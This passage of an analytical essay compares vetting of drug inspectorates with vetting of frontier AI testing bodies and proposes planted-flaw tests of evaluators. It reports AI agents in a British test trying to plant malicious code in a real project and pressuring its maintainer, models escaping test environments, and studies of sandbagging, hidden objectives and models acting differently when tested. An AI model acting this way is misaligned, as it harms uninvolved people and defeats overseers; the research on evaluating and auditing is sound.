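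The listing is therefore almost no evidence that Indonesian syrups are now safe. It is slightly reassuring, because vaccines and syrups depend on some of the same laws and management. A listing requires every indicator for the national regulatory system to be fully implemented, and the WHO praised BPOM's central quality system. But BPOM also had a quality system in 2022, and it did not make up for the missing test.

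The WHO listing was for vaccine functions, as ANTARA, the national news agency, correctly reported. *Indonesia’s Food and Drug Authority Earns WHO-Listed Authority Status* (2026), a story by the state broadcaster RRI, described it as recognition of the country's system for regulating "medicines and food products". A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the WHO had checked how BPOM oversees cough syrup.

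### Does vetting predict safer medicines?

The Indonesian deaths prove that PIC/S membership does not guarantee safe medicines, but they don't show whether it makes medicines safer on average. Suppose vetting is useless and each country has a 1% chance of a mass poisoning each year. Among 50 vetted countries over ten years, the chance of at least one poisoning is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If vetting halves the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance is still about 92%. At least one poisoning is therefore nearly as likely if vetting halves the risk as if it does nothing.

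A comparison between countries looks more favourable to PIC/S at first. BPOM's slides list 16 countries where authorities identified contaminated children's medicines between 2022 and 2024, among them the Gambia, India, Pakistan and Uzbekistan. Only Indonesia belonged to PIC/S. Roughly a quarter of the world's countries are members, so we would expect about four on the list if membership made no difference.

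This is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of the audits from that of wealth. Most PIC/S members are rich countries, whose drugmakers can afford reliable suppliers and whose authorities had good inspectors before joining. The slides also count countries where contaminated medicines were found, even when the medicines were made elsewhere. The Gambia, for instance, found syrups made in India, so its place among the 16 reflects Indian oversight more than its own.

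Recalls would also be a misleading measure, because a regulator that looks harder finds more problems. BPOM announced the contaminated syrups in the same month it developed a test for them, so a count of recalls would have made its performance look much worse just as it improved.

A fairer study would use foreign inspectors' findings and follow each inspectorate over time. Researchers could count how often American or European inspectors later found serious faults in factories that a local inspectorate had passed. They could do this for several years before and after the inspectorate joined PIC/S, and compare the change with that in countries that had not joined. Because countries joined in different years, a general improvement in the industry would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of membership. Serious inspection faults are also far more common than mass poisonings, so researchers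 would not have to wait for more poisonings to get data.

Such a study would still have to choose when to start measuring, because applicants often reform before they are admitted. Starting at admission would miss much of the benefit. Starting at the application would capture more of it, but would also credit PIC/S with reforms that a government was going to make anyway. Applicants that PIC/S delayed for reasons unrelated to their inspectors' work, such as the pandemic, would make a useful comparison group, though probably a small one.

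## Who tests frontier AI models, and who checks the testers

Public institutes, non-profits and companies test AI models that other organisations have built. They try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it breaks rules when it works unsupervised. Governments and customers usually can't repeat the tests, so they face much the same problem as a regulator reading a foreign GMP certificate. But most AI testing bodies started work without anything like a PIC/S audit. The EU does vet some assessment bodies in advance, but they don't test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

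### The main testing bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The government set it up in 2023 and funds it, but AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, so the companies decide how much it gets. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", through which it gets far more access than an ordinary customer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four frontier models, one of them before its release. AISI can also test models with the developer's safety filters switched off, to see the most they can do.

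The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. CAISI needs no permission to test a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

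In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework for the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders could not judge whether the reviewers were looking for the right things.

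METR is an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models and says it takes no money from the companies that make them (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). It gets access through separate agreements with each company. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave it "employee-like access" and agreed that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). For a separate investigation of security incidents, Anthropic let METR read transcripts and question employees, who could share confidential information. That agreement ran for eight weeks, and METR could extend it only with Anthropic's consent.

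No outside body vetted METR before Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic set out what it wants from evaluators, including expertise in how evaluations go wrong and financial independence from the company they evaluate. The criteria are sensible, but the company being evaluated decides who meets them.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point because bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only a contract. METR could still announce that a company had shut it out, which would embarrass the company but not oblige it to change anything.

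SE Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. Such ties are hard to avoid when most people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that make them or know people who work there. PIC/S also draws its auditors from a small profession, but it can choose them from dozens of countries.

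In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors who work inside a company end up friends with the staff they should criticise. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators therefore have to get close to a company to understand it. Rotating them would help prevent such friendships, if there were enough evaluators.

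The EU's AI Act uses a different kind of assessment body, called a "notified body", to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, including some that identify people by their faces. The company that wants a certificate chooses and pays the body. The body can examine technical documentation and, where necessary, the training data and the model, and it can refuse or withdraw the certificate. For many other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the Act lets companies assess their own systems.

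General-purpose models come under the European Commission's AI Office instead. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information about these models and to evaluate them itself or through experts it appoints. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no outside body appears to have vetted the AI Office's ability to test models.

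| Body | Who appoints and pays it | Access to models | Power to compel | Vetted before it began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | By agreement, sometimes before release or without safety filters | None | Not known to have been |
| CAISI | US government | By agreement; published weights without one | None | Not known to have been |
| METR | A non-profit that says it takes no frontier-lab money | By agreement, up to employee-like access | None | Only by companies that admit it |
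| EU notified bodies | National authorities designate them; companies choose and pay them | Documents and, where necessary, data and model | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate | Yes |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and access | Yes, backed by fines | Not known to have been |

### The new demand for auditors

Two American initiatives will soon create much more work for AI auditors. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), adopted in July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*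 (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies accepted in December.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires an auditor | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The six signatories |
| When | Every year from 2028 | By 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
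| Auditor's competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | No published requirement |
| Auditor's independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer; fee cannot depend on the result | "Independent" and "external", without a published definition |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Whether the company's safety controls work |
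| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No published requirement |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The Illinois rules on auditor independence are fairly strong. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors who own shares in the developer or whose fee depends on a favourable verdict. It also requires the audit report to name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. An auditor married to one of the developer's managers would presumably have to disclose this, although the ban covers only financial interests.

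The rules on competence are weaker. A firm can point to the experts it has hired, but it doesn't have to show that they have ever found a serious problem. The section on audits also names no authority to approve auditors beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is qualified. The state attorney general could perhaps argue later that a developer that hired an unqualified firm had not had a proper audit.

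The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but according to Krywko nobody has yet set one for a rigorous AI audit. The law also requires auditors to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, but not to test the models. A developer could therefore pass even if its framework overlooked a danger, much as a drug inspectorate can pass an audit if its procedure is consistent but omits an important check.

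An auditor in Illinois can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict copying and even note-taking. The developer then decides what to redact from the published report, though only on grounds such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. Officials will therefore find it hard to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

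The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. It suggests that companies start looking for auditors now, and says cybersecurity auditors might learn the work by 2028. But the companies in the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire auditors within four weeks.

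The accord specifies very little about who these auditors should be and leaves their job unclear. Under the September text, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking controls might mainly involve reading logs and interviewing staff, while monitoring a model's safety would require testing it. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for the controls, so they will be hiring auditors a month before the auditors have those standards to check against.

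The accord is voluntary, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use these meetings to define what makes an auditor competent, but they would then be deciding who is qualified to audit them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body to test models before release. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under a government regulator.

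The head of one audit firm asked who would audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), and a practising auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both would probably gain from rules that kept competitors out, but the worry about undercutting is reasonable. If clients choose their auditors and nobody checks the work, a firm that spends two weeks on an audit can charge much less than one that spends three months, and it will probably also find fewer problems.

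### Accreditation and EU designation

The usual way to check a testing laboratory is accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, reads the laboratory's procedures, visits it and watches its staff at work. The main standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write but does not apply. It covers impartiality, staff competence and the validity of methods, and calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

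This works best when the right answer is known. An assessor can give a drug laboratory a syrup with a measured amount of ethylene glycol and see whether it reports the correct figure, but no one has a reference AI model with an agreed level of dangerous capability. AI testers also change their methods every few months to keep up with new models, while accreditation usually covers a stated list of methods. None of AISI, CAISI and METR appears to hold this accreditation for its model tests.

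Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited firm can confirm that a developer assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work, but it may not know how to test whether the developer's latest model deceives users. Similarly, Indonesia's national medicines laboratory was accredited but had no test for ethylene glycol.

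EU law requires notified bodies to be designated. A candidate applies to the notifying authority in its country and states which kinds of AI it wants to assess. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, with other documents. The authority checks that the candidate is independent of the companies it will assess, that its staff have the right knowledge and that it has liability insurance. The body must not have helped design or advised on the systems it assesses.

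The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the candidate is accredited and two months if it is not. The candidate can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides, so no single country has a veto, as each member does in PIC/S. The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

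An official system for vetting AI assessors is therefore possible, and it can include a way to remove bad assessors. But the EU's criteria, like most of the indicators on the PIC/S checklist, mainly concern what a body has and how it works. For example, the Act does not require an applicant to show how often it detects faults that someone else has planted.

### Joint testing by national institutes

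Government AI institutes can compare their work more directly by testing the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024 and since renamed, began with a small trial. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are published, on academic knowledge, false statements about a text it was given, and abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques engineers use to make a model run more efficiently. Two institutes could therefore disagree about what was nominally the same model without either having made a mistake.

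The network's next exercise, in early 2025, was larger. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages including French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two models with published weights. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

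The safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. The participants concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that both human and AI graders needed clearer instructions. For example, without a rule for answers that begin with a refusal and then give half of what the user asked for, one person can mark such an answer safe and another can mark it unsafe.

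These disagreements were between graders, and the exercise was poorly suited to revealing disagreements between institutes. If one institute tests in Kiswahili and another in French, a worse result in Kiswahili may come from the model, the translation or the institute. To tell which, several institutes would have to test the same model in the same language without consulting each other.

Even then, some of the difference would be chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of a certain kind of prompt, and two equally good institutes each try 600 of them chosen at random. The standard deviation of the difference between their results is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 600), or about 1.7 percentage points, so they would differ by more than about 3.4 points only one time in 20. With 60 prompts each, a gap of 10 points would be unremarkable. The institutes would need to agree in advance how large a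 gap needs explaining.

Unlike a tablet, an AI model can behave differently depending on who appears to be testing it. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the identity of the supposed user, Krywko reported. The average effects were small, but the models tended to be more cautious when the supposed user worked for an AI company. Two institutes could therefore get different results because the model recognised one of them.

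A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems with the methods rather than on the models' scores. This was sensible for such a new kind of test, but it means the exercises don't yet vet the participants. When accredited laboratories take part in comparisons, a laboratory with an outlying result has to investigate the cause. The network has published no equivalent pass mark for its members.

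### The British institute's July 2026 test

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, AI agents acted on the internet against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this happened in 10 of 122 runs, which gave seven AI models the same kind of cybersecurity challenge. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

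Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

The report is unusually frank about AISI's own role. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended, which may have encouraged the agent to look for other ways. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July through its general monitoring. Stopping the runs and isolating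 the machines then took about an hour.

AISI already restricted internet access in all its other evaluations, so an outsider who asked for a list of exceptions would probably have found the weakness before the agents did. As far as is publicly known, nobody had that job. The institute has since started to build tighter network controls and live monitoring, and to check that its challenges are solvable. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

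Other testers have had similar trouble. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real computer systems from an outside firm's test environment. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but the environment had been misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The model's developer and its tester each had a reason to emphasise the other's role in the July test. Anthropic first responded that the test showed the need for a "broader conversation" about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said it was analysing the incident in depth and noted that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

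In August AISI could not yet say when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how much it believed the scenario was fictional. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went beyond the test even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. In October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and on the broader lessons.

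AISI found the problem itself, published it within a week and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR has the right expertise, but AISI chose it and was negotiating the review's scope with it. Parliament and Britain's National Audit Office can examine AISI like any other part of government, but neither specialises in containing AI agents. No outside specialist has the regular job of checking whether AISI's new safeguards work.

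## Applying the inspectorate audit to an AI testing body

Most of the 11 components on the PIC/S checklist make sense for an AI testing body too. The main exception is GMP, because there is no agreed standard yet that frontier models must meet. Researchers can also test an AI testing body's competence in a way that drug inspectors have never been tested, by building a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the body finds it.

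### The eleven components

| PIC/S component | Counterpart for an AI testing body | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation and conflicts of interest | Right of access to models, including unreleased ones; rules on staff who own shares in developers or move to or from them | The EU's AI Office has legal powers; AISI, CAISI and METR rely on agreements |
| 2. Policies for inspectors | Formal authorisation to work on dangerous capabilities; a code of conduct | Each body sets its own |
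| 3. GMP standards | Agreed rules for developing models safely, with limits that a test result can breach | **None** |
| 4. Inspection resources | Enough trained evaluators, including specialists in fields such as biology and hacking | No agreed minimum |
| 5. Inspection procedures | Choosing tests by risk, following up surprises, internal review of findings | No common procedure |
| 6. Performance standards | Share of known flaws the body finds, and how often it raises false alarms | **None in regular use**; research trials only |
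| 7. Enforcement | Power to delay a release, order corrections or withdraw a model | **None for AISI, CAISI or METR**; the AI Office can fine |
| 8. Alerts and crises | Fast warnings between testers, developers and people at risk | Bodies report incidents individually |
| 9. Laboratories | Computing capacity, isolated test environments, validated methods | Exists, but methods differ |
| 10. Market surveillance | Retesting released models and collecting users' complaints | Partial |
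| 11. Quality management | Internal audits, corrections, annual review by management | Partial |

The lack of an agreed standard for AI models affects almost everything else. If a laboratory finds 1% ethylene glycol in a syrup, the syrup fails because the limit is 0.1%. An AI testing body that finds a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts has no agreed limit to apply. It can check the result against the developer's own safety framework, but another developer may have set a different threshold.

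AISI doesn't expect to fill this gap soon. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. Measurement also needs work first, and *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for evaluating the safety of advanced AI. Without them, a numerical limit would be hard to enforce, since a developer could choose the tester whose method gave the lower number.

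Rules on conflicts of interest would be much easier to copy. Under the PIC/S interpretation guide, staff declare their interests when hired, regularly after that, and whenever their circumstances change significantly. The auditor reads several declarations and checks what the inspectorate did about any conflict. In AI testing, the most important case would be an evaluator who is negotiating a job with a developer. The institute should require the evaluator to disclose this at once and stop working on that company's models. It could also keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two.

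Computing capacity is the counterpart of a medicines laboratory, and it limits what a tester can find. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, an institute with the capacity for only 10 runs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). With 60 runs, that falls to about 5%. PIC/S auditors may skip parts of the laboratory evaluation if an accreditation within the past five years covers all the necessary tests, but five years would be far too long for AI testing.

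PIC/S also expects an inspectorate to investigate high-risk complaints immediately, and its guide specifies that the procedure should cover weekends and public holidays. AISI could have benefited from similar cover during its July 2026 incident, which began on a Saturday and went unnoticed until Tuesday.

Drug enforcement has only a partial equivalent for AI, even in principle. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, much as a drug company recalls a batch. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. A testing body therefore needs to be able to act before release, whereas a drug inspectorate can do useful work afterwards.

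### Scoring a hypothetical institute

Suppose a country set up an AI testing institute three years ago. Assessors score it on six indicators using the WHO's scale: 0 if there is no evidence, 0.25 if the institute has started on what the indicator requires, 0.75 if that is fully in place but new, and 1 if it is fully in place and has a track record.

| Indicator | What the assessors find | Score |
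|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | Agreements with two of five leading developers, but no legal right | 0.25 |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | In force since the first year, with signed declarations and records of action taken | 1 |
| Computing capacity | Enough for every planned test for three years | 1 |
| Evaluation procedure | A second team has reviewed every report since the institute opened | 1 |
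| Incident alerts | Complete procedure with weekend cover, introduced two months ago | 0.75 |
| Detection of planted flaws | Nobody has tested it | 0 |

Nobody knows whether the institute can find a dangerous flaw, even though its score of 4 out of 6, or 67%, looks respectable for a young organisation. If the assessors had left out the indicator for finding such flaws, as PIC/S does, the score would have risen to 4 out of 5, or 80%, because they had checked less.

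The total can also rise without any improvement, because in a year or so the alert procedure will have a track record and earn full marks even if it hasn't changed. Institutes with different levels of access can get the same access score. If the indicator required a legal right, an institute with agreements covering four of the five developers would also get 0.25, though it could test models from twice as many companies.

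A second institute could reach the same total with nearly opposite strengths. It scores 1 each for its legal right of access, its sound evaluation procedure and its several years of good results on planted flaws. It scores 0.75 for its computing cluster, which is new, 0.25 for its conflict-of-interest policy, which is still a draft, and 0 because it has no alert procedure. A government that relies on the first institute risks missing a dangerous model, while one that relies on the second gets skilled testers, some of whom may be hoping for a job with the company they are testing.

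The WHO's scoring method would catch some of this, because a regulator can't reach level 3 if it scores 0 on any required item. Neither institute could reach that level if all six indicators were required. But the rule only works if detecting flaws is one of the required items.

### Watching an evaluation

An assessor could accompany a testing team through a whole evaluation, from the choice of tests to the final report. Several PIC/S indicators would transfer almost unchanged. The assessor would watch whether the team tests the most dangerous capabilities, whether it changes its plan after an unexpected result, and whether it investigates important problems in depth. For example, if a model fails every hacking task, a good evaluator will not just record a score of zero but will read the transcripts to see whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or ran into a broken tool.

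The assessor should also inspect the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which the company's models reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. An observer who picked an affected environment could have exposed the fault in a minute by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

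Watching an AI testing team at work has the same weakness as watching inspectors in a factory, because the team will prepare and a few evaluations are a small sample. But AI testing has a large advantage over drug inspection, which is that its transcripts can preserve what the model did even if the tester missed it. An inspector's report contains only what the inspector noticed. Assessors of an AI testing body can therefore reread a random sample of old evaluations and count what the testers missed.

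Anthropic's search shows why a second reading is worthwhile. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But rereading transcripts can't reveal a danger that the testers never ran a test for.

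An institute's response to a mistake is also worth observing. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it added new safeguards. It was ready to resume most of its work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's response is much like the corrective plan an inspectorate writes after a PIC/S audit, except that PIC/S auditors would evaluate the plan.

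### Planting flaws in models

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known early experiment with a planted flaw. The researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the graders.

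Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although only one team worked without it. The experiment also included only one flawed model and no sound ones, so it can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

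*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added sound models, meaning ones that do not sandbag (hide how capable they are). A "red team" prepared five models for a "blue team" to examine. Two performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the red team was allowed to give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

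The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Labelling all five models sound without testing them would have produced three correct classifications.

In the second round, the team did find that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer made it show its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as the training brings out what it can do.

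The main successor in 2026, *AuditBench*, is much larger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

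The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an existing automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
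| Conversation, plus a method meant to push the model towards honesty from the inside | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

More tools didn't always help. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't tell from noise. The checklist largely lists an institute's equipment, and this finding is a good reason to test the whole institute as well.

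The way the researchers planted the flaw mattered even more. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. It gave a much smaller improvement on models trained on conversations, and almost none when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. If an examiner picked five models at random from the whole collection, the agent would find all five flaws about 7% of the time (0.58^5). If all five came from the easiest group, its chance would be about 49%. An examiner could therefore make the same tester look good or bad by choosing the cases.

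A stronger investigator would probably do better, and human experts might too. But AuditBench contained no sound models, and ten guesses per model make success easier. In practice, developers would soon ignore an institute that listed ten possible faults for every model.

### How many planted flaws are enough?

Five cases are too few to prove much. A tester that finds 70% of flaws has a 17% chance of finding all five (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). To show with 95% confidence that a tester finds at least 90%, an examiner needs at least 29 different cases without a miss, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If the examiner allows one miss, the number rises to 46.

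| Share of flaws the tester really finds | Chance of finding 5 out of 5 | Chance of finding 29 out of 29 | Chance of missing at most 1 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 95% | 75% | 92% |

The longer tests protect the public well, but they often fail good testers. An institute that finds 95% of flaws is better than the 90% the examiner requires, yet it would fail the 29-case test about three times out of four. Publishing the result with its margin of error would be more sensible than announcing a pass or a failure. A government could then decide how good a tester it needs for a particular purpose.

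Testing for false alarms doubles the number of cases. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of sound models, a tester must assess 29 sound models without a false alarm, which brings the total to 58 models. The blue team had 160 hours for five models, or 32 hours each. At that rate, 58 models would take 1,856 hours, about a year's work for one person. An institute with dozens of staff could do this, but not every month.

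The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the flaws that matter. Twenty-nine versions of the same flaw would mostly test one skill. Flaws that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident, and nobody can draw a random sample of the dangerous flaws in future models. The result is therefore a detection rate only for the flaws tested, but it would still be more direct evidence of competence than anything PIC/S collects about drug inspectors.

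### Objections to the comparison

Frontier models change much faster than drug factories. An application to PIC/S can take six years, after up to four years of pre-accession. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. At that pace, it would study about 90 during a six-year application. By the end, its methods might have little in common with those the assessors first saw.

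This is a strong objection to copying the PIC/S timetable, but a much weaker one to vetting. Conflict-of-interest rules don't become obsolete when a new model comes out, so assessors could examine them every few years and test skills more often. If an institute received five new planted flaws every quarter, it would have faced 30 after 18 months, enough for the 29-case calculation if its skill had stayed about the same. If it began to miss more, the assessors would find out within months. They could also follow the WHO and list an institute for particular functions, so that a new kind of cyber test wouldn't raise doubts about its work on biology.

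There are also few peers to do the auditing. PIC/S has 57 members, while the international network of AI institutes has about ten. The workload would be manageable, because sending three people to audit each of ten institutes every three years would take ten auditor visits a year, or one from each institute. Independence is a bigger difficulty, because the people best placed to judge an institute are often already working with it. For example, AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work on best practice with its Australian counterpart, and it issued a joint statement on collaboration with Germany in June. Planted flaws reduce this problem because the examiner knows the right answer in advance, which leaves a friendly auditor less room to be generous.

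Developers' control over access is a harder problem. A drug company can't choose which parts of its factory an inspector may enter, but most AI testing bodies see only what the developer agrees to show them. A highly skilled institute could miss a flaw because the company refused to let it train the model. Vetting can't create a right of access, but it can at least assess skill separately from access, by testing the institute on models to which it has full access and requiring each of its reports to state what the developer withheld. Examiners could also run the planted-flaw test twice, once with full access and once with only the access that developers usually give, to show governments how much the restrictions reduce the institute's ability to find flaws.

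The evidence on how much access testers need is mixed. The fourth team in the 2025 experiment failed without the weights or training data, and only training brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models. But the best tools in AuditBench worked without access to the model's internals. That result doesn't justify limiting testers to an ordinary chat window, because some of those tools control how the model's answer begins or what role the model plays, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do.

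The most troubling objection is that models may behave well because they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) introduced a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how oversight could deteriorate. By December, AISI's pre-release tests indicated that several properties that help people monitor models were weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

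A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and researchers disagree about how often its behaviour changes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

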